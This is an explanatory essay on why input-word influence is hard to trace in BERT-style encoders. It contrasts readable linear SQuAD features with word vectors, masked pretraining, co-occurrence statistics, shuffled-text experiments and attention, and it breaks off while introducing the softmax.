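# Why It Is Hard to See How Input Words Influence the Output of BERT-Style Language Models

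## From weighted features to learned vectors

BERT is a language model, a program that has learned to predict words from the words around them. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced it in *BERT* (2018) as a common starting point for many language tasks. Programs built on it sort documents by topic, find the answer to a question in a passage, or identify which person a pronoun refers to. People who rely on such a program often want to know which words led to a particular output. For example, if it marks a customer's letter as a complaint, they may want to know whether the word "refund" mattered, or "again", or the two together.

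In older language-processing models, people could look up how input words influenced the output. *Grad-SAM* (Barkan, Hauon and colleagues, 2021), a paper on explaining BERT's predictions, draws the usual contrast between traditional models, which put weights on explicit features that people can interpret, and BERT, which relies on stacked layers with hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This contrast combines two differences, what the numbers are attached to and how many there are. We can separate them by looking at an older question-answering model.

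### A score that adds up

A linear model starts from a list of features, which are properties of the input that a person has chosen and named. Each feature has a value x, often just 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", and a weight w, which the model learns from examples. The model multiplies and adds:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each term wᵢxᵢ is the exact contribution of feature i to the score. Setting xᵢ to zero subtracts wᵢxᵢ from the score, whatever values the other features have. The contributions of all the features add up to the score.

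A score cannot always be divided among the input words. Suppose it contains the term 4·x₁·x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the word "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and x₂ does the same for "bad". When both words are present, the term equals 4. Removing either word, or both, lowers the score by 4. The words cannot each have contributed 4 to a total of 4, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide the 4 between them. A linear model avoids this problem only because its designer has to list "not bad" as a separate feature with its own weight.

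### What causes precipitation to fall?

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, built a linear model of this kind on a large scale. SQuAD is a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia passages, and every answer is a span of text from the passage. One question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" The passage describes precipitation as a product of the "condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity", and the answer is "gravity".

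Their model is a logistic regression, a linear model whose scores are converted into probabilities. A parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence) first proposes candidate spans, and the model computes a score for each. A candidate's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each candidate's score. The model chooses the candidate with the highest score, and the difference between two candidates' scores determines the odds between them.

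Each feature has a name and a description. Some measure word overlap, which is the number of words the question shares with the candidate's sentence, with rare words counting for more. Others record the span's length or its part of speech, and "gravity" is a single noun. Dependency paths record the chain of grammatical links between the candidate and a word that the question and the sentence share, here "fall". Lexicalized features pair a particular word in the question with one in or near the candidate. For "gravity", one of these pairs "cause" in the question with "under" in the passage. It makes sense to give this pair a weight, since a human reader also has to work out that "under" indicates a cause here and not a place.

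Rajpurkar and colleagues do not print the learned weights, so the ones below are invented. The features are real.

| Feature present for the candidate "gravity" | Invented weight |
|---|---|
| Question has "cause", passage has "under" attached to the span | +1.4 |
| Question has "fall", answer is "gravity" | +0.9 |
| Path from a shared verb to the span through one modifier link | +0.8 |
| Span is one or two words long | +0.3 |
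| Score | 3.4 |

If the rival candidate "drizzle", from the next sentence of the passage, scores 2.4, then "gravity" leads by 1.0, and the model gives it odds of about 2.7 to 1 over "drizzle". Removing the pairing of "cause" with "under" lowers the score of "gravity" to 2.0, so "drizzle" wins. Anyone with the table can work this out by hand, without running the model again.

Even here, the contributions belong to features, not to individual words. The weight of 1.4 belongs to a pair of words, and "falls" in the passage is part of several features. Deleting "falls" would also change the parse, and therefore the list of candidates. Tracing the contributions back to words means going through the program that extracts the features, but each step has a description in English that a person can follow.

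### 180 million features

The full model has 180 million features, most of them lexicalized pairs or dependency paths. BERT-base, the smaller of the two models that Devlin and colleagues mainly report on, has 110 million parameters. So the model with the readable weights is the bigger one. (BERT-large, with 340 million, is bigger than both.)

The comparison slightly favors the linear model. A short question and one sentence can form only so many pairs, so a single candidate has a tiny fraction of the 180 million features, and all the other terms are zero. BERT-base uses most of its parameters on every input. Still, size alone does not make a model unreadable. If all 180 million features were present at once, their contributions would add up just as exactly, and one could sort them and read the top of the list.

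It does not make a model good either. The logistic regression reached an F1 of 51.0, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers. People reached 86.8, and a simple word-matching baseline about 20. To find out which features mattered, Rajpurkar and colleagues removed one group at a time and measured F1 on the development set, a portion of the data held back from training:

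| Model | F1 on development set |
|---|---|
| All features | 51.0 |
| Without lexicalized features | 45.4 |
| Without dependency paths | 46.4 |
| Without both | 35.8 |

Removing any other single group lowered performance by at most 2.9 points. Removing the lexicalized features lowered it by 5.6 points and removing the paths by 4.6, a total of 10.2, but removing both lowered it by 15.2 (last row). Each group apparently makes up for part of the loss when the other is removed. So although the contributions to any one score add up exactly, the importance of features to the model's accuracy does not, and a test that removes one thing at a time will understate the combined effect of two overlapping things.

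The same experiment also shows the limits of readable weights. The model scored 91.7 on its training questions but 51.0 on questions it had not seen. Without lexicalized features, the training score fell to 53.5. Evidently, a large share of those word pairs have weights that fit accidents of the training data. Such a weight is easy to read, but it shows only that two words once appeared together near a right answer. Stronger regularization (a penalty that keeps weights small) did not help, as it made performance on the development set worse.

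### The case against reading weights

Overfitting aside, there are more general reasons to distrust weights, and they apply to small and well-behaved linear models too.

If two features always have the same value, only the sum of their weights affects the score. Weights of 2 and 0 give the same predictions as 1 and 1, or as 5 and −3. The choice between them depends on the penalty used in training. The SQuAD model uses a penalty on squared weights, which favours an even split. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1. A weight of 0 therefore doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, since it may result from the penalty. Features in real text are rarely identical, but they overlap constantly. For example, a model that counts both shared words and shared word pairs counts much of the same evidence twice.

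A feature's weight also depends on which other features the model includes. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) notes that when a model predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. This is presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated.

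A stranger case is a feature that gets weight only because it cancels noise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two channels of a brain recording. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. Channel 2 picks up only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which equals s. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although channel 2 contains no information about the signal.

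An uninformative channel can even get more weight than an informative one. In their next example, channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. The noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the right label, and channel 2 alone has a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by putting twice as much weight on channel 2 as on channel 1, so a surgeon who relied on the weights would operate in the wrong place.

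This could happen in text. Long sentences share more words with a question by chance, so a question-answering model might put a negative weight on sentence length only to correct its word-overlap feature, even if long and short sentences contained the answer equally often.

In a later paper, *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) conclude from such cases that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its data arose. Their medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading, and so will give age a weight. They think examples like this cast doubt on whether it makes sense to say that the model bases its diagnosis on age. They grant that simple models can make some interpretations easier, for instance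 when a model with few non-zero weights leaves fewer features to investigate.

Lipton's objection is more about people than statistics. He distinguishes several meanings of "transparent". One is that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model with a great many features fails that standard, and a compact neural network may do better. Another is that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, a standard that heavily engineered features fail. For example, one feature in the SQuAD model is a range of frequency scores between 7.9 and 10.7, which has a definition but hardly an intuitive meaning.

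A contrast with BERT remains after these objections, because the weights still show how each feature affects the model's score. The cancelled-noise example shows that a large weight on channel 2 doesn't mean channel 2 contains the signal, but if channel 2 were unplugged, so that its reading went to zero, the score would change by exactly the value of its term. When two features always agree in training, the split of weight between them may be arbitrary, but once training is over the split is fixed, and it determines what the model would output if the two ever disagreed. Lipton is right that no human could simulate the whole model, with its 180 million weights, but finding which words led to one output requires only the weights of the features that the candidate has.

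*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) also gives mathematical support to the old intuition. It compares classes of models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their predictions, such as how few features one would have to change to flip a decision. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, linear models are strictly more interpretable than neural networks in this sense. With a linear model and yes-or-no features, one can rank the features by how far changing each would move the score toward the other decision, then change them in that order until the decision flips. With a neural network, changes can interact, so no such ranking is reliable in general. The result concerns the hardest cases in each class, and a particular trained network may be easier. Like the "not bad" example, though, it traces the difficulty to how a model combines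 its numbers.

### Tokens, vectors and layers

BERT differs from the SQuAD model at nearly every step, and following the differences requires some vocabulary.

A token is the unit of text a model reads, and may be a whole word or part of one. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and splits rarer words into parts, so a long chemical name may become five or six tokens. Any method that measures the influence of words on BERT works on tokens, so someone has to decide how to combine the results for the tokens that make up a word.

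A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, noted that many systems of the time represented words only as positions in a vocabulary, which did not capture that "big" is closer to "large" than to "Tuesday". They trained simple models to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and kept the vectors the models learned. Words used in similar ways end up with similar vectors. Arithmetic on the vectors even captures some relations between words. Subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Queen". But nobody chose what the individual numbers should mean, so a weight on the 37th number, for example, has no description in English.

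Using learned vectors does not by itself hide how each word affects the output. Consider a classifier that averages the vectors v₁ to vₙ of the words in a sentence and applies a linear model with weights w to the average. Writing w·v for "multiply matching numbers and add", the score is w·(v₁ + … + vₙ)/n, which equals w·v₁/n + … + w·vₙ/n, with one term per word. The features no longer have names, but each word still has an exact contribution, because its vector is the same wherever it occurs and the vectors are combined only by averaging.

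A layer is a stage of computation that takes in a vector for every token and outputs a new vector for each. The vector that a layer produces for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. BERT-base has 12 layers, and each hidden state contains 768 numbers. Layers include non-linear functions, which cannot be written as weighted sums. Without these functions, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear model. They allow terms like the one for "not" and "bad" to arise anywhere in the stack without anyone having listed them.

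Pretraining is training on plain text that nobody has labelled for a task. The model learns to predict words in the text, so the text already contains the correct answers. BERT's main pretraining method is masked language modelling, which hides some of the tokens and trains the model to predict them from the rest. Its pretraining text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words), far more than anyone could label by hand.

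Fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into a question answerer or a complaint detector by adding a small output layer and then training all the parameters further on labelled examples of that task. The added layer is usually a linear model, so a fine-tuned BERT ends in the same kind of sum as the SQuAD regression, and one can calculate exactly how much each of the 768 numbers in the final hidden state contributed to the score. But those numbers have no names, and each may depend on every token in the text.

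### ELMo, BERT and the encoders of 2026

ELMo introduced that last dependence at scale in February 2018. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) pointed out that earlier methods for pretraining word vectors allowed only one vector per word, so "bank" had the same vector near "river" as near "loan". ELMo runs two networks over the text, one left to right and the other right to left, and each keeps a running summary, called a hidden state, of what it has read so far. ELMo builds each token's vector from the hidden states of both networks, so the vector depends on the whole sentence. With these contextual vectors, the averaging classifier's sum no longer separates neatly by word. There is still a term w·v for "bank", but part of its value comes from "river".

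Adding ELMo's vectors to an existing neural model for SQuAD raised its F1 from 81.1 to 85.8, about 35 points above the logistic regression of two years before. Peters and colleagues reported improvements on all six tasks they tried. They kept ELMo's parameters fixed and supplied its vectors as extra features to a model trained for each task, so researchers still had to design a separate model for every task.

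BERT followed in October. It replaced the two one-way networks with layers in which every token can draw on the tokens on both sides at once, and most of the task-specific machinery with fine-tuning. The best version, a combination of several BERT-large models, scored 93.2 on SQuAD. One of Devlin and colleagues' experiments suggests that fine-tuning plays a minor part in the loss of readability, even though it changes every parameter in the model for one task. On recognizing names in news text, a fine-tuned BERT-base scored 96.4 on the development set, while a separate network that used frozen BERT vectors as its features scored 96.1. Most of what the task needed was already in the contextual vectors before fine-tuning, and presumably so was most of the mixing of words.

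Models of this kind are called encoders because they turn text into vectors. The chatbots most people know are decoders, which write text one token at a time. Decoders have since had most of the attention, but encoders are still in use. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recommends them wherever the input has a bounded length and the output is a label, a span or a retrieval score. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) attributes their continued use mostly to their low running cost and good performance for their size.

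*UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists some current uses of encoders: finding the documents that a chatbot consults before it answers, filtering the text on which larger models train, and scoring outputs when those models learn from feedback. On well-defined tasks, a fine-tuned encoder often matches a much larger decoder at a fraction of the cost. Newer encoders, including ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT, have extended the family to longer inputs and more languages. *NeoMME* (2026) cites a comparison of encoders and decoders with matching shapes and training data, in which the encoders did better at classification and retrieval and the decoders at generating text. The two UltraBERT models are tiny beside a current chatbot and close in size to the two BERT models of 2018. The larger has 380 million parameters and the smaller has 150 million, which is fewer than the number of features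 in the SQuAD regression.

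## Pretraining on which words occur together

BERT gets most of its training before anyone has picked a task for it. Researchers call this training self-supervised because the model predicts words hidden from a text, and the hidden words themselves serve as the right answers. The model can learn that "bank" has two meanings or that "under" can indicate a cause without anyone writing this down, but only as far as it helps predict the hidden words.

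### My dog is hairy

The training program of Devlin and colleagues takes a stretch of up to 512 tokens and chooses 15% of the positions at random. It replaces the tokens at 80% of the chosen positions with a special mask token, replaces those at another 10% with random tokens from the vocabulary, and leaves the rest unchanged. In their example, the text is "my dog is hairy" and the program chooses the last word. The correct answer is "hairy" whether the model gets "my dog is" followed by a mask, "my dog is" followed by a random word such as "apple", or the original sentence.

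Pretraining uses this mixture because the mask token never occurs in the texts of a real task, and a model that made predictions only at masks might produce poor vectors for ordinary words. With the mixture, any token may be wrong or may be one the model has to predict, so the model needs a useful contextual vector for every token. The benefit is modest, as a name-recognition network that used frozen BERT vectors scored 94.9 with the mixture and 94.0 when masks replaced every chosen token.

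At each chosen position the model computes a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these into probabilities just as the SQuAD regression did with its candidate answers. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

L = −(1/|M|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the positions i in M

Here M is the set of chosen positions, xᵢ is the original token at position i, and x̃ is the altered text. If the model gives "hairy" a probability of 0.02, that position contributes −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it contributes 0.7. After each batch of text, the training program changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

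The model cannot see the word at a masked position, so it has to build the final hidden state there from the other words. It can use words on both sides of the gap, which helps considerably. When Devlin and colleagues trained a model of the same size to predict each word only from the words to its left, it reached an F1 of 77.8 on SQuAD, compared with 87.9 for masked training alone.

BERT has a second pretraining task, next-sentence prediction. The model receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second follows the first, as it does half the time. "The man went to the store" might be paired with "he bought a gallon of milk" or with a sentence about penguins. BERT gets 97% to 98% of these right. Random pairs usually differ in topic, so a model can probably solve most of them by checking whether the words on the two sides tend to occur together. Removing this task lowered BERT-base's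 score by 0.6 points on SQuAD and 3.5 on QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with more intensive training, dropped next-sentence prediction.

Pretraining BERT-base took about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words and four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Two newer papers test changes to the training method, both of which still take the correct answers from the text itself. In a small BERT pilot, *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) found that drawing new masks on each pass works better than giving each text one fixed set. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that encoders do better if they first learn to predict the next word and then switch to predicting masked words.

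### Five times as often as chance

One thing that helps with filling gaps is knowing which words tend to occur near each other. The usual measure of this is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a word w and a nearby word c,

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the share of all pairs of nearby words that consist of w and c. P(w) is the share with w as the first member of the pair, and P(c) is the share with c as the second. Suppose w is "loan", with a probability of 0.01, and c is "bank", with a probability of 0.02 (both far higher than in real text). If the words were independent, they would make up 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of the pairs. If they actually make up 0.001, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. A PMI of zero means the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI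 means they occur together less often.

One could make a table with a row for every word, a column for every nearby word, and the PMI in each cell. Two words with similar rows appear near the same words. According to the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics, such words tend to have similar meanings.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that the most popular training method in word2vec, the software for Mikolov and colleagues' word vectors, learns a compressed version of this table. The method gives each word two vectors, **w** for when it is the word in question and **c** for when it is a neighbor. For each pair that occurs in the text, training raises the product **w**·**c**. It also draws k random neighbors for the same word and lowers the product for those.

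The two pressures balance at a particular value. Take a million pairs with the probabilities above, and k = 1. "Loan" and "bank" occur together 1,000 times, and the random draws produce the same pair about 200 times. The method treats **w**·**c** as the log of the odds that a pair is real, and the odds here are 1,000 to 200, or 5 to 1. So the best value of **w**·**c** is the log of 5, which is the PMI. With larger k there are k times as many random pairs, and the best value becomes

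**w**·**c** = PMI(w, c) − log k

(Logarithms are natural, so log 5 is 1.6.) Word2vec factorizes the PMI table after subtracting a constant from every entry. It finds two much narrower tables, one of word vectors and one of neighbor vectors, whose product is that adjusted table.

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell, and in practice they aren't. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With k = 1, the training objective was 31% away from its best possible value when each vector had 100 numbers, and 7% away when each had 1,000. When the vectors are too short to reproduce every cell, training leaves larger errors on rare pairs in order to fit the frequent ones more closely.

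According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), word2vec learns only from how often pairs of words occur together, and its vectors follow the main directions of variation in a table very close to the PMI table. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same mathematics to hierarchies of concepts. Words that are close in a hierarchy of meanings occur together more often than distant ones, and this is enough to arrange their vectors hierarchically.

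A model that did only what word2vec does would be fairly easy to explain. Each cell of the PMI table has a plain meaning, and anyone who doubts a cell can check the sentences it was computed from.

### From pairs to combinations

BERT is a descendant of word2vec. In an appendix called "From Word2vec to BERT in 4 steps", Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, start from word2vec and change one thing at a time. First they split words into smaller tokens. Then they replace the few neighboring words with the whole sentence, minus the hidden word. In the third step they replace the product **w**·**c** with a non-linear function g that takes in the hidden word's candidate t and the entire context C at once:

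p(t | C) = e^g(t, C) / Σ e^g(t′, C), summed over all tokens t′

The fourth step is to add a lot of data and computing power.

The third step makes the model hardest to explain. Word2vec compares the word with one neighbor at a time, so there is a separate number for each pair. The function g can contain terms that depend on three or even thirty words jointly, like the linear model's term for "not" and "bad", so it need not be a sum over neighbors. There are too many such combinations to list in a table. With BERT's 30,000 tokens, a table of pairs has 900 million cells, but a table of triples has 27 trillion, about 8,000 times the number of words in BERT's pretraining text. Almost all the cells would be empty, and the model has to generalize to those combinations from others.

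Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, devised a way to check whether masked models really learn such large combinations. They built simplified models in which the number of layers limits how many tokens can interact. Each layer squares its input, and squaring a sum produces products of its terms, so the limit grows quickly, from 3 tokens with two layers to 9 with four and 33 with six. They trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used them to rewrite some of the stories as imitations that contain only interactions up to a known size. The text limited to three-token interactions includes "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

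They then trained an ordinary four-layer BERT on the real stories and tested it on the imitations during training. On the three-token text, it improved little after 10,000 steps. On the nine-token text, it stopped improving at around 30,000. On the text with interactions of up to 33 tokens, it was still improving when training ended at 100,000 steps. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure for generating the imitations is imperfect, but it is clear enough that the model first learned interactions among a few tokens and later learned interactions among more than nine.

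Other studies agree on this order. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models' predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then those of word pairs, and only later depend on context in subtler ways. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learn tokens predictable from a short context first and those that need more than 256 tokens of context last. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a text generator that also trains by filling in masks. Until it had trained on about 70 million tokens, the words it produced had no detectable relation to each other. After that, the relations stretched over longer and longer distances.

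Models seem to learn grammar more suddenly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tracked when parts of a masked model begin to specialize in particular grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. The parts specialized within a brief window, along with a steep drop in the loss, and the model's grammatical abilities developed afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this specialization during training, those abilities failed to develop, but suppressing it only briefly made the final model better.

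### Training on scrambled sentences

By 2021, some researchers had argued that BERT's layers learn to carry out the steps of a classical language-processing system, such as identifying parts of speech and then parsing. Sinha and colleagues suspected instead that masked models do well mainly because they learn which words occur together. If so, a model should be able to learn most of what it needs to do well from sentences whose words have been shuffled.

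They pretrained RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, on books and Wikipedia after shuffling each sentence so that no word stayed in its place. Other versions kept short runs of two, three or four words intact. As a baseline, they used a corpus of words drawn at random according to their frequencies, so it had no information about which words occur together. They also trained a model on normal text without position information, the part of the input that marks each token's place. They then fine-tuned every model on normal sentences.

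The tasks came from GLUE, a standard collection of English tests, and from PAWS. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In PAWS, it decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and the two share most of their words, so word order ought to matter. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

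| Pretraining | QQP | QNLI | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 91.3 | 92.5 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 91.0 | 89.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Normal text, no position information | 87.8 | 77.6 | 63.4 | 57.2 |
| Random words at natural frequencies | 85.6 | 66.9 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| None | 81.5 | 62.2 | 65.7 | 56.6 |

On average across the tasks scored by accuracy, the model pretrained on shuffled sentences was only 3.3 points worse than the normal one. The model that could learn only from word frequencies was 18 points worse. Keeping runs of four words intact when shuffling reduced the gap to 1.3 points. These averages exclude CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The shuffled model scored 31 on CoLA and the normal one scored 52, but the normal model's score varied by about 21 points between training runs.

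During fine-tuning, models learn much of the word order information that these tasks require. When Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning examples and tested on normal sentences, even the normally pretrained model fell from 94.5 to 72.0 on PAWS, though it lost only about three points on QNLI.

The model in the third row of the table learned from real sentences, with all their co-occurrences, but did about as badly as the one with random words, which is puzzling if co-occurrence is what counts. Missing position information may be part of the reason. Without positions, every mask in a text enters the model as the same vector, so the model has to make the same prediction for every gap. A full stretch of 512 tokens has about 60 masks. *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) reports an experiment that fits this explanation. In an artificial language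 with a known grammar, leaving out positions made almost no difference with one mask per sentence, but the difference grew as the number of masks increased.

A model also uses positions to learn which words are close together. Sinha and colleagues trained another model on text in which they had shuffled words across all 512 tokens, not just within sentences. It scored 77.3 on PAWS and 77.6 on MNLI, well below the model trained on words shuffled within sentences but far above the one without positions. So "which words occur together" has to mean something like "which words occur in the same sentence", and a model needs positions even to learn that.

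The shuffled models did poorly on one of the tests that involve no fine-tuning. The researchers mask a verb, as in "The letters from the bank ___ late", and check whether the model gives "were" a higher probability than "was". The nearest noun is "bank", so the model has to identify "letters" as the subject. On a set of such sentences from Wikipedia, the normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled one 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Co-occurrence within a sentence is apparently not enough to predict the correct verb form reliably.

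### Word order does matter

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled models retained some information about word order. They trained a simple classifier on the models' vectors for normal sentences to tell which of two words came first. With 2,000 examples, it was right 82% of the time for the normal model, 66% for the shuffled one and 50% for the model without positions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models with positions receive each word's place as input, and the classifier may just be recovering that input.

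Their explanation of how order survived the shuffling is more convincing. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words and then split them into tokens, so the parts of a long word stayed side by side and in order. That is enough for a model to learn which position follows which. In short sentences, neighboring words also often end up next to each other again by chance. When Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on text shuffled after splitting, the models' position vectors showed a much weaker pattern. They attribute what remained to sentence length, since certain words, such as "thank", are more common in short sentences.

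They also tried harder tasks. On two of them, the shuffled model scored only about 2 points below the normal one, much as on GLUE. On the others it scored 8 points lower on average. It scored 61.1 on a reading-comprehension test, compared with the normal model's 73.5, and 55.7 on WinoGrande, compared with 62.9, where guessing gives 50. WinoGrande contains problems such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names fit equally well with the other words, so identifying "he" requires working out who explained something to whom. Both WinoGrande and the reading test were filtered to remove examples that a model could solve by word association.

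In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) wrote a program that searches for the ordering of a sentence's words to which a language model assigns the highest probability. They concluded that one can rarely rearrange a sentence's words into a sentence that means something substantially different. "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse" is an exception, since cat and mouse can trade places, but most people would still guess the original order. Shuffling a sentence therefore removes less information than one might think. Sinha and colleagues answer that syntax is about the actual order of the words, not the most likely one, and a reader who always assumes that the cat did the chasing will be wrong when the mouse did.

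### Is it solely co-occurrence?

People sometimes describe BERT as having learned "solely co-occurrence statistics". This is a good description of word2vec if it means statistics about pairs of words, but a poor one of BERT, given the combinations of more than nine tokens in Rende and colleagues' experiment. The phrase could also mean any regularity in which tokens appear where, but that includes everything anyone could learn from text alone, even grammar. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) illustrates this with artificial grammars that build sentences out of hidden symbols, much as English builds them out of noun phrases and verb phrases. Given enough text, a model can reconstruct the hidden symbols from the correlations between visible words and a masked one, so counting which words go together is one way of learning a grammar.

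The interesting intermediate claim is that BERT has learned which words occur together in a sentence, in combinations of any size but regardless of order. Sinha and colleagues say that this "largely" explains the success of pretraining, and they make a good case for GLUE scores after fine-tuning. But their experiments show only what is sufficient for a high score. A model pretrained on sentences with shuffled words does nearly as well as a normal one, so the task requires little information about word order from pretraining, though the normal model may still use it.

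Some of their results suggest that the normally pretrained model does use word order. After fine-tuning the models on normal sentences, they tested them on shuffled ones. On MNLI, the normally pretrained model's accuracy fell from 86.1 to 68.1, while that of the model pretrained on shuffled text fell only from 82.6 to 76.7. Part of the larger drop may have occurred because the normally pretrained model had never processed shuffled text before, but the accuracy of a model that ignored word order would not have dropped.

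A retest supports this. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) correctly recovered 9% of the grammatical links between words from the vectors of Sinha and colleagues' shuffled model, compared with 82% from those of BERT-base. The gap in the original study was much smaller, 69% against 80%, but that study trained nearly a full parser on top of the vectors. The parser got 74% even with the model pretrained on random words, so it must have worked out many of the links itself.

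BERT therefore does not rely solely on which words occur together, although it may rely mostly on this for many of the tasks people use it for. This makes its output harder to explain, because a word may affect the output through its associations with the other words, through its grammatical role, or both, and a list of important words does not show which.

### Inherited influence

To find out why "cause" and "under" had a large weight in the SQuAD regression, someone could search the task's training examples for that pair. BERT has no list of named features to start from. The training program changed the parameters in whatever way made the hidden words more probable, and some of the resulting combinations were also useful for other tasks.

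Pretraining also accounts for much of what a fine-tuned model does. Sinha and colleagues compare a normal model with one that has the same architecture and fine-tuning examples but no pretraining. The normal model scores 92.5 on QNLI, and the one without pretraining scores 62.2. The 30-point difference comes from pretraining on books and encyclopedia articles that were not written for QNLI.

Because of this pretraining, a word can affect a fine-tuned model's output even if it never appears in the fine-tuning examples. Suppose a company fine-tunes BERT to detect complaints, and none of its example letters contains the word "reimbursement". A linear model that starts with all its weights at zero would leave that word's weight at zero, so the word could not affect the score. In BERT, "reimbursement" probably has a vector close to that of "refund", because the two words occur near similar words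 in the pretraining text. If fine-tuning makes "refund" count toward a complaint, "reimbursement" will probably count too. The company would want that, but the same thing can happen with "solicitor" if solicitors in novels mostly appear when people are quarreling. If the model then classified a polite note from a solicitor as a complaint, the company could read all its example letters without finding out why.

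## How BERT's layers mix the words of a text

After training, BERT's parameters are fixed, like the weights of the SQuAD regression. The regression multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. BERT instead uses its parameters to calculate, separately for each text, how much of every token's vector to mix into every other token's vector. It does this 12 times in a row.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation and named it the Transformer. Its encoder reads the original sentence, and its decoder writes the translation. Devlin and colleagues kept the encoder with few changes and dropped the decoder.

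### Three vectors for each token

McCormick and Ryan (2019), in *BERT Word Embeddings Tutorial*, ran BERT-base on the sentence "After stealing money from the bank vault, the bank robber was seen fishing ..." The sentence becomes 22 tokens, including the punctuation and the two special tokens that BERT needs with every text, a classification token at the start and a separator at the end. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, and all three occurrences of "bank" have the number 2,924.

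The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. It adds a position vector, which depends only on the token's place in the text. It also adds a segment vector, which indicates whether the token belongs to the first or the second of two texts, such as a question and a passage. The sum, after a rescaling step explained below, is the token's first hidden state:

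h = LayerNorm(token vector + position vector + segment vector)

At this point the three occurrences of "bank" differ only because of their positions. The model needs the position vectors because the rest of the calculation treats the text as an unordered collection of vectors. Vaswani and colleagues computed their position vectors from sine and cosine waves, and found that learned ones worked about equally well. BERT uses learned position vectors.

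### One attention head

Each layer has two parts, called sublayers. The attention sublayer mixes information between tokens, and the feed-forward sublayer then transforms each token's vector separately.

In BERT-base, the attention sublayer consists of 12 attention heads that work side by side. Each head has three matrices of learned parameters, Q, K and V, which turn a hidden state of 768 numbers into three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each. For the token at position i, these are its query, key and value:

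qᵢ = hᵢQ  kᵢ = hᵢK  vᵢ = hᵢV

(BERT also adds a learned constant, or bias, to each.) The head compares the query of token i with the key of every token j, including token i itself, and computes a score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √64

It then turns the scores into attention weights, using the same formula that turned the SQuAD regression's scores into probabilities. This formula is known as the softmax:

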